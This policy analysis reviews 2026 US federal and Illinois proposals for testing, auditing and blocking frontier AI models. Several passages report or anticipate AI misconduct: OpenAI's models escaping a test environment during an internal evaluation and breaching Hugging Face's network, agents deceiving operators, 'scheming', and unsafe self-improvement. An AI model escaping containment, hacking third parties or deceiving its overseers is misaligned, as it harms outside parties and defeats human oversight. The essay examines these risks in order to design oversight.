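Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and is in line to chair it. Her framework has six points and no legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). It covers frontier safety as well as children's use of AI, worker training, defenses against AI-powered cyberattacks and American influence over international standards.

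Cantwell wants NIST to write safety standards for frontier models. The standards would cover catastrophic risks, such as loss of control and AI agents "escaping secure testing environments", and would have to address open-source models. The government and outside groups would continuously test the models subject to the standards, and independent auditors would check whether developers were complying. Developers would also disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

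A Democratic committee aide, speaking anonymously, gave Roll Call examples of how to divide the testing. Tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while a private tester might be the better choice for finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. That's a sensible starting point, but some cases fit both categories. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they escaped from a test environment and then broke into another company's network. A private group might know more about the escape, and a government cyber agency more about the break-in.

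"Continuous" is the most ambitious word in the framework, and it could describe two different programs. Testers might examine a model at intervals during its training, which could reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses the model. Or they might keep attacking a released model's safeguards to check for new ways around them. Testing during training would require access to a company's unfinished work, whereas attacking a released model requires little more than a customer's account. A bill would have to specify which program Cantwell means, or fund both.

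The framework's largest gap is enforcement. The aide said the mechanism "will have to come out during discussions" and could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Such penalties would punish a developer for breaking a rule, but Roll Call reported no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. It also reported no criteria for which models the standards would cover, and no rule on who would choose or pay the outside testers. These details decide how strict a testing law is, so for now the framework mainly shows which agencies Cantwell would rely on.

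Cantwell's position has changed considerably in a few months. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write CAISI into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Cantwell said that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models and dismissed proposals for "self-certification", according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

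Some Republicans may be open to part of this. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee when Cantwell published her framework, had recently said that he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, though he also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill and that they intended to make the legislation bipartisan. Splitting it up would help the easier parts, such as cyber defense, to pass, but the testing mandate could then fail to pass.

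### Warner's risk board

Sen. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, treats testing mainly as a security problem. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST within 90 days of enactment. The heads of NIST, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add people from outside government: technical experts who work with AI companies, technical experts who don't, and specialists in building evaluations. Members who couldn't get a security clearance would lose their seats.

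Despite its name, the board would regulate nobody. The bill gives it no power to demand a model, order a fix or stop a release. Its main task is to develop a process of technical evaluation for deciding which capabilities are dangerous. It would also write best practices on several subjects:

- a standard format for model cards, the technical summaries that developers publish with their models
- cybersecurity at AI companies
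- ways to judge the risk from employees who have access to the models
- how much money and other resources developers should put into safety and security research

The conflict-of-interest rule may cause trouble. Members would have to stay out of any deliberation or vote from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit", but a decision about which capabilities are dangerous affects every large developer. A strict reading would exclude the board's industry experts from the discussions for which the secretary had appointed them, while a loose one would allow them to help decide whether the law applied to their own employers' models.

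### A frontier model defined by what it can do

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Warner's bill, which has no compute threshold, defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that could seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health and safety.

This definition is attractive because it covers models based on how dangerous they are. It would include a small model that could guide a bioweapons project, even if training it had been cheap, but not an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. Congress also wouldn't need to revise a numerical threshold every time engineers found a more efficient way to train models.

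A developer can add up a model's training operations from its own records, but it must test the model to learn what it can do. Under Warner's bill, a developer would therefore have to evaluate a model to find out whether it had to offer the government a chance to evaluate it. A company that preferred not to find out could run tests too easy to reveal the model's capabilities.

The board's evaluations should eventually fill in the definition, but the registry could open before the board first meets. NIST would have to open a registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment, and providers (the bill's usual term for companies that release models) would have to register a frontier model before releasing it. The board wouldn't have to meet until day 120, and it has no deadline for its first findings. The bill also doesn't say that those findings bind anyone. Until the board issued findings,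 each provider would have to decide what "high levels of performance" means for its own models. A provider could contest the need to register, under procedures that NIST would write.

The words about modification make the definition much broader. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train the refusals away. The definition would cover such a model because of what it could do without the refusals. The bill also sets no minimum for revenue or spending, so it might cover a small company or even a university, although neither would fall in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

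### Twenty-one days at the NSA

Warner's bill would require providers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The executive order now in force gives the government up to 30 days with a model, but participation is voluntary for developers.

The bill directs the NSA to run a secure test-bed and open it to other federal agencies, independent experts and companies that operate critical infrastructure or maintain its software, but it doesn't require the NSA to test the models it gets access to. An electricity company, for example, could check whether a new model finds holes in the software that controls its grid, and repair them before criminals could use the same model. Sharing the test-bed may be the most useful idea in the bill, because it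 would protect people even if the model were released.

The release would probably go ahead. After testing, the NSA's director would share guidance with the provider to inform "voluntary vendor actions". If the testers found on 15 June that the model could take over a hospital's network without human help, they could warn the provider, but the provider could still release the model unchanged a week later. To block the release, the government would have to rely on another law, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

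The bill's penalties apply only to a provider that fails to submit its model, and it sets no specific fine for skipping the registry. NIST's director would report the violation to the attorney general, who would then give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and grant the NSA access. A provider that did both would presumably owe nothing, so it could ignore the duty once and risk only an interruption in its sales. A provider that still refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the minimum fine would be roughly 2% of its revenue. The bill sets no maximum, so the actual fine could be much larger.

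Warner's bill also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the duty to give access depends on a commercial release. In August, Warner and four colleagues cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for federal action. OpenAI's models had escaped "during an internal evaluation", in the words of the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office. Warner's bill would not have given the NSA access to those models before that evaluation.

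NIST would also run a public database of AI safety and security incidents. Companies would report incidents voluntarily, and NIST would have to consult the developer or provider before publishing information about a safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require every frontier developer to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

### The SAFE AI Act, from outline to draft

SAFE AI Act is short for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, but its sponsors' first announcement was vague about evaluations. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, they promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, with "strong government oversight and due process". Jacobs added civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop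 models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Maloy came closest to describing an outside test. She said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" and that companies ought to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The "outside set of eyes" could have meant a government scientist, a licensed private evaluator or an auditor who never examined the model directly.

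The discussion draft seems to assign testing to the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act rely on private verification organizations instead. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

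Other federal regulators already work inside the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and bank examiners have long had desks at the largest banks. Evaluators based at an AI company could test a model early and ask its engineers about odd results. Sending every model to the NSA would create another copy of the weights for a spy to steal, and on-site testing would avoid that. But the evaluators would depend on the company for computers and day-to-day cooperation, and they might start to see the product as its employees do. Regulators can limit that second risk by rotating inspectors, which is easier with more than 50 nuclear plant sites than with five AI companies.

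Testing before internal use would partly close the gap in Warner's bill. OpenAI's models got out while the company was evaluating them, so a required pre-deployment evaluation could have led to the same accident with federal staff present. Evaluators would need secure places to work, and someone would have to check those places before testing began.

Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. For example, CAISI might tell a company to use no more than four times the computing power for its next model that it used for its last one. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

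These powers fit well with a testing scheme. A test covers only the model the testers were given. If a company's AI systems can produce a much stronger successor within a month, the evaluators will always be reporting on the risks of an outdated model. A limit on growth gives them time to catch up. It also intrudes far more on a company's business than a test does, and opponents will surely say that it holds American developers back while Chinese ones carry on.

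The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for instance, could presumably seek compensation for a breach like the one in July. Liability would give a company a reason to keep looking for faults after its model passes the government's tests.

Hashim and colleagues object most to the timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, those measures would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential term begins.

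The text may well change before anyone introduces it. In November, Beyer said that the sponsors were still taking advice from experts and coordinating with the committees that would handle the bill. As of 4 December, Hashim and colleagues described it as the only bipartisan bill among SAFE, FRONTIER and MONITOR, because one Republican backed it.

### The argument over government testers

The best argument for government testers is that they can lawfully use classified information about weapons. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear device, a tester has to know which designs would work, and most of that knowledge is classified. A private tester who received a plausible design from a model could not lawfully check whether it would work. At Cantwell's hearing, Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research center, pointed out that the government already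 employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts and called pre-deployment testing "the role of government".

OpenAI makes much the same argument. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* credits the federal government with capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defense against weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI has a stake in the outcome, and it published the blueprint on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Its point about classified knowledge is still right, but it applies to a limited set of tests, since finding out whether a model lies to its users doesn't require a security clearance.

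Supporters of government testing also argue that federal employees don't need an AI company's business. Safety claims about AI still "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). "Entirely" is an overstatement, because developers have worked with CAISI on tests before release, as OpenAI's blueprint mentions. The worry about vendors is still fair, and may soon apply to more vendors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

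However, the government has its own interests in AI models. Federal agencies buy them, and the NSA could have a use for one that is good at breaking into computers. Agencies also have a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw they discover or keep it secret for intelligence work. Warner's bill would have them study whether the procedure can handle flaws in AI systems. An agency that sometimes gains from keeping a flaw secret is an awkward choice as the public's main tester, even if it has the best people for the job.

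It is harder to say whether the government could find enough of those people. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team of ten evaluators needs three weeks for each one. That makes 90 weeks of work a year, which two teams could manage. But the SAFE AI Act would also cover internal deployments. If each developer put a new version into internal use every two weeks, there would be about 130 models to test a year. That would require nearly 90 evaluators, most of whom could earn far more at the companies they were testing.

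Private evaluators could offer higher salaries but would recruit from the same small group of specialists. ARI, which organized the September letter to the Senate, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must take initial responsibility because an independent private market for this work doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop. Government-approved private firms could gradually take over, but in the framework that ARI (2026) published in August, the government alone would still impose "every binding consequence". ARI's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks Congress could buy in all the testing it needs, but it doesn't prove that a federal office could build up its own staff any sooner.

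The bills differ in who is harmed by slow testing. Warner's 21 days would run whether or not the NSA had finished, so an understaffed agency would leave the public without a warning but would not delay the developer. A bill that held a model back until the evaluators were done would delay the developer, which would then press for quick approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, that pressure would fall on evaluators who worked in the developer's own offices. Congress could reduce the pressure by setting a deadline for each test, with a right to extend it when a result looks alarming.

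Political control is the most serious objection, and Democrats have raised it themselves. In August, Warner and his colleagues described the administration's approach to frontier models as "ad hoc and unpredictable". The legal group Protect Democracy sued to find out how the government evaluates models, and got 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the policy only "very partly". Democrats are now proposing to give more testing power to some of the same agencies. An administration could punish a company by testing its models slowly and strictly, and could hurry a friendly company's models through.

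None of the three plans removes this danger. NIST, the NSA and the Commerce Department all answer to the president. Warner's board would include outsiders, but the commerce secretary would select them. His bill forbids the NSA from excluding a company from a separate intelligence-sharing program because of the company's political views, but it has no such rule for model testing. Private evaluators would not solve the problem either if a Commerce Department official decided which of them got a license, as under the FRONTIER Act.

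Published standards would probably help more than a change of testers, because a company could point to the rule it had met and a court could check whether it had. Cantwell's framework and the SAFE AI Act both call for government standards. But under the SAFE draft the emergency power would take effect almost at once, while the standards would presumably be among the measures delayed for 18 months. Until then, a commerce secretary could halt a model before the government had said what counted as safe, much as the department did to Anthropic in June. Developers' protection would depend on the "due process" the sponsors have promised.

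## Bipartisan Senate bills: compulsory federal testing and power to block models

Two Senate efforts involving Republicans would also have the federal government do the testing. One is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. The other is an unpublished draft that the Senate's Republican leader helped negotiate in September 2026.

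S. 2938 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and would bar developers from releasing a frontier model unless they took part in it.

### Taking part without having to pass

The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

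A developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the department whatever it needs to run the tests. That may include:

- the model's code and weights
- the data used to train it
- its "interface engine" (probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model)
- detailed information about its training and architecture

This is much more than Warner's bill would require. His bill would give the NSA a working copy of the model, while this one would also let the Energy Department ask how the company made it. Developers guard their training data closely, partly because competitors can learn from it how to copy a model.

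A developer that failed either duty could not legally release the model, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. But the bill does not require the model to pass the tests. If a developer cooperated fully and the department reported that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, S. 2938 would not stop the company from releasing it.

The bill's text contains no approval step, but some descriptions imply one. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval". The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, more accurately described a duty to submit product information before deployment.

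The bill could still delay a release, depending on what "participate" means, which the bill doesn't define. Sending over the weights and answering questions would cause little delay, but if developers must wait for the department to finish its tests, the department could hold up a model for months, because the bill sets no deadline.

Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's bill, with no upper limit. That minimum is more than a fifth of daily revenue for a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A start-up that substantially modified someone else's open-weight model would face the same minimum, and the department could ask it for training data it had never had.

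The bill also sets no start date for the duty to participate, so the duty would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before the program existed. Read literally, the text would bar anyone from releasing a frontier model in the meantime. A court would probably avoid that reading, but the sponsors should fix the text.

### What the department would test for

The program would collect data on how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the model. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

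Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would try to get past each model's safeguards. Under the bill, they should be as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies and use methods at least as good as those expected in the real world. The bill also calls for independent outside assessments "to the extent feasible", so private testers might take part unless the department decided that using them wasn't feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found.

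Some of these risks are much easier to test than others. Testers can check for deception by putting a model in a situation where deceiving someone would help it reach its goal. But red teams can't measure the model's effect on the labor market, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it.

The definition of loss of control is also too broad to be much use. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would qualify. By this definition, the likelihood of an incident is close to 100% for every model. The bill sets no threshold of severity like the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so the department would have to choose its own.

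Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to analyze the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would cover automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and assess whether the government needs a new agency or more money. The program would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and might rewrite itself to escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

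The bill sets no pass mark because the department would first gather test results and report them to Congress with recommended standards. Congress would then decide what a model must do to pass. This order is reasonable, since nobody yet knows what the standard should be. However, the testing would be classified and the bill doesn't require the department to publish anything, so outside scientists might be unable to check the evidence Congress receives.

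### The choice of the Energy Department

The bill gives no reason for having the Energy Department run the program, and neither sponsor appears to have publicly explained choosing it over the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models.

The most likely reason is the national laboratories. The Energy Department oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. They have secure buildings, scientists with security clearances and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, all of which would help with a classified test of whether a model could assist a weapons program. Cantwell made a similar argument in a September 2026 post, quoted in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). She said that "meaningful legislation" would require experts at the national laboratories to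 test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. Her October framework assigned NIST to write the standards, but the laboratories could run tests under either department.

Their advantage is smaller for the other items on the bill's list, such as scheming or civil liberties. The bill also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out, so the department would have to find the money and would presumably move the first testers off the laboratories' existing work.

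### The same bill in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on "their bill". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) identified it as the 2025 text, S. 2938. Blumenthal was still promoting the Energy Department program at a hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). As of early December, the two senators do not appear to have published a successor bill or amendments.

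They argued in their letter that the summer's hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But the bill was written before those incidents. Like Warner's bill, it would not have stopped the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, because its ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start training, so the Energy Department might have examined OpenAI's models earlier, but only if officials had asked for them.

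Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, told the hearing that Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so that investigators could trace what an agent did and why. Congress could easily add both proposals to S. 2938.

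Hawley had announced a separate bill the day before the hearing. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Roll Call reported no testing requirement in the bill.

### The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

John Thune of South Dakota, then majority leader, was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cantwell also gave her views. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

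Within a day, disagreements emerged over how far the bill should go, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and January. As of early December, the negotiators do not appear to have introduced a bill or released a text. Most of what is known about the planned bill comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously to Reuters while the terms were still changing.

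On 11 September, those sources told Rozen that the draft would create a "duty of care", requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

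More detail on testing emerged three days later. According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

In negligence law, a duty of care requires people to take reasonable precautions when their conduct could foreseeably hurt others. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in the same business do. This works well for surgeons because there are many of them, but less well for AI developers, since there are only a handful and they might all be skipping the same precaution. The auditors' tests could therefore become the main evidence on whether a developer had done enough.

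As reported, though, the secretary could test models but would not have to, so an administration that disliked the law could leave every model untested. S. 2938 requires developers to take part in testing but attaches no consequence to the results. A law that combined the compulsory program with the power to block models would be stricter than either proposal.

The negotiators had not agreed on who would do the testing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, called this the main fight. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with "government experts" to test their models, and Cantwell specified the national laboratories. They may also have disagreed about what to test for. Cruz's public description of the bill mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, while Cantwell's included cyberattacks. A law limited to biological and nuclear threats would not have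 covered the hacking incidents that had given the talks much of their urgency.

The courts' role was also unsettled. If officials needed a judge's approval to block a model, the developer might release it before the judge ruled. If officials could block it before going to court, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the developer would lose sales while it waited for a ruling, even if it eventually won.

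### What Democrats could reuse in 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, so Democrats will usually need Republican support. S. 2938 already has a Republican sponsor, Hawley, and a complete text. Like H.R. 9925, it will lapse in January, but Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce it the same week. The Senate originally sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell is in line to chair.

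It is unclear how many Republicans would follow Hawley. At his own hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa mostly stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody of Florida seemed more open, asking witnesses about transparency and incident reporting, but neither requires a government test.

The negotiated draft had more influential Republicans behind it. Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race. Having said so publicly, he will find it harder to reject federal oversight on principle. But there is no agreed text, and Thune and Cruz were negotiating when their party held the majority. They might want more, such as broader limits on state law, in return for supporting a bill that Democrats had written.

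S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would also give the party's allies less than they have asked for. ARI and its co-signers wanted binding government standards, but the bill would only produce recommendations for Congress to consider. Democrats could present it as a first step, though some of their supporters might reasonably worry that no further steps would follow.

### The argument over testing before release

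Most of the Republican objections are about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. The underlying argument is that a compulsory test would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. S. 2938 formally applies to any developer that releases a frontier model in American commerce, but the Energy Department would have trouble collecting the penalty of $1 million a day from a Chinese company that had put its model's weights online.

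Hawley answers that AI systems are products, and that a company that recklessly makes one should be responsible if it shuts down a hospital or a bank. That is a good argument for accountability, but it leaves open how long a test should take, which mostly determines the competitive disadvantage. The extra delay could be small if government testers work alongside the developer's staff in the last few weeks before a release, but if they start only when the developer has finished, the release is delayed by the full length of the test.

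Some critics expect the bill to lead to a licensing system. Chemical Facility Security News argued that a duty to hand over information, backed by penalties, is already a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's text supports that prediction, since it orders the department to recommend licensing requirements and mentions nationalization. Its statement of purposes, however, says that Congress should base its regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". The critics are probably right about what the sponsors want, but the department could not impose a licensing system unless Congress passed another law.

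A power to block models raises the fear of arbitrary decisions much more directly. Five Democratic senators had already expressed that fear in their August letter to the administration. The September negotiators responded by proposing to let companies go to court, but a judge can do little without a standard to apply, and both sides could easily dispute what "reasonable" means.

Trump has said that existing law already gives the government adequate tools. Testimony at the hearing from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, partly supported this view. He said that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be used against AI developers. But he warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer is liable for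 harm even if it wasn't careless.

Unlike testing, liability doesn't delay releases, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion released a model that did $500 billion of damage, its victims would never recover most of their losses, and the developer would have had too little reason to prevent damage beyond the first $50 billion. For harms of that size, testing before release is worth some delay. Hawley is pursuing both approaches, which makes sense if testing is for catastrophes and liability for smaller harms.

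The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House document that described "layers of controls and audits" for companies to implement, and Trump called it "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, replied that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "just empty declarations". OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on a law that "materially raises the safety bar", but Roll Call did not report that the company had endorsed Hawley's bills or mandatory government testing before release.

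## Illinois's audit law and the dispute over state authority

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's legal guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Congress has only discussed requiring such audits. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 unless Congress overrides the law first.

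### What the auditor checks

The law requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

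Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with one long section of the law, which requires the developer to:

- publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, its risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its internal use of models
- publish a report on each new model by the day of release, including a summary of its risk assessments
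- send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines with the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act

Illinois's audit is broader than the FRONTIER Act's, which covers only the framework. But an Illinois auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the developer's own tests are too easy. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but sets no minimum for how strict the approach must be.

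The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a critical report could give the state attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case. This gives the audit some force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

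### Independence, publication and penalties

As in the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the developer chooses the auditor, the auditor doesn't need a license, the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Illinois's law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the developer consulting services could also audit it.

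The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep its redactions. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first results may not appear until 2029.

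A developer that skips the audit, breaks its framework or fails to report a serious incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. If each missed audit counts as one violation, a developer that skipped three in a row would owe at most $7 million in penalties, less than half a percent of the smallest covered company's revenue over those years. The maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act is $1 million a day.

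Illinois took most of its law's text from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). The California law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither requires an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves.

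### The executive order of December 2025

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 despite a White House campaign against state AI laws. In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December, he signed an executive order telling the White House science office to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws that conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also directed agencies to challenge state rules and threatened to withhold federal funds (MultiState, 2026, *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*).

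An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Ending the Illinois audit requirement would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order works mainly through lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. It does not seem to have deterred states much. Six months later, they were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

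### What each federal plan would do to the audit

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can write a federal rule as a "floor", which lets states demand more, or as a "ceiling", which doesn't. The main proposals would treat the Illinois audit quite differently:

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Suspended |
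| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bars state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date | Probably ended |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Keeps stronger state rules | Survives where it is stronger |
| September Senate draft | Displaces state laws on some of the same risks | Probably displaced, at least in part |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unclear | Unclear |

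Obernolte and Trahan's first text, released in June as a draft, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the Illinois law alone. The document is better evidence because it came from one of the sponsors.

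If a president had signed that draft on 1 July 2027, Illinois would have lost its first two and a half years of audits. In exchange, every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed a federally licensed evaluator to report twice a year and judge whether its safeguards were adequate, which is a stricter check than the Illinois audit. But CAISI, which was to license the evaluators, would have lost its authority after three years, at the same time as the states regained theirs.

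**Section 9 of the July bill** is narrower in subject but permanent. It would provide that no state could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits and verification, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

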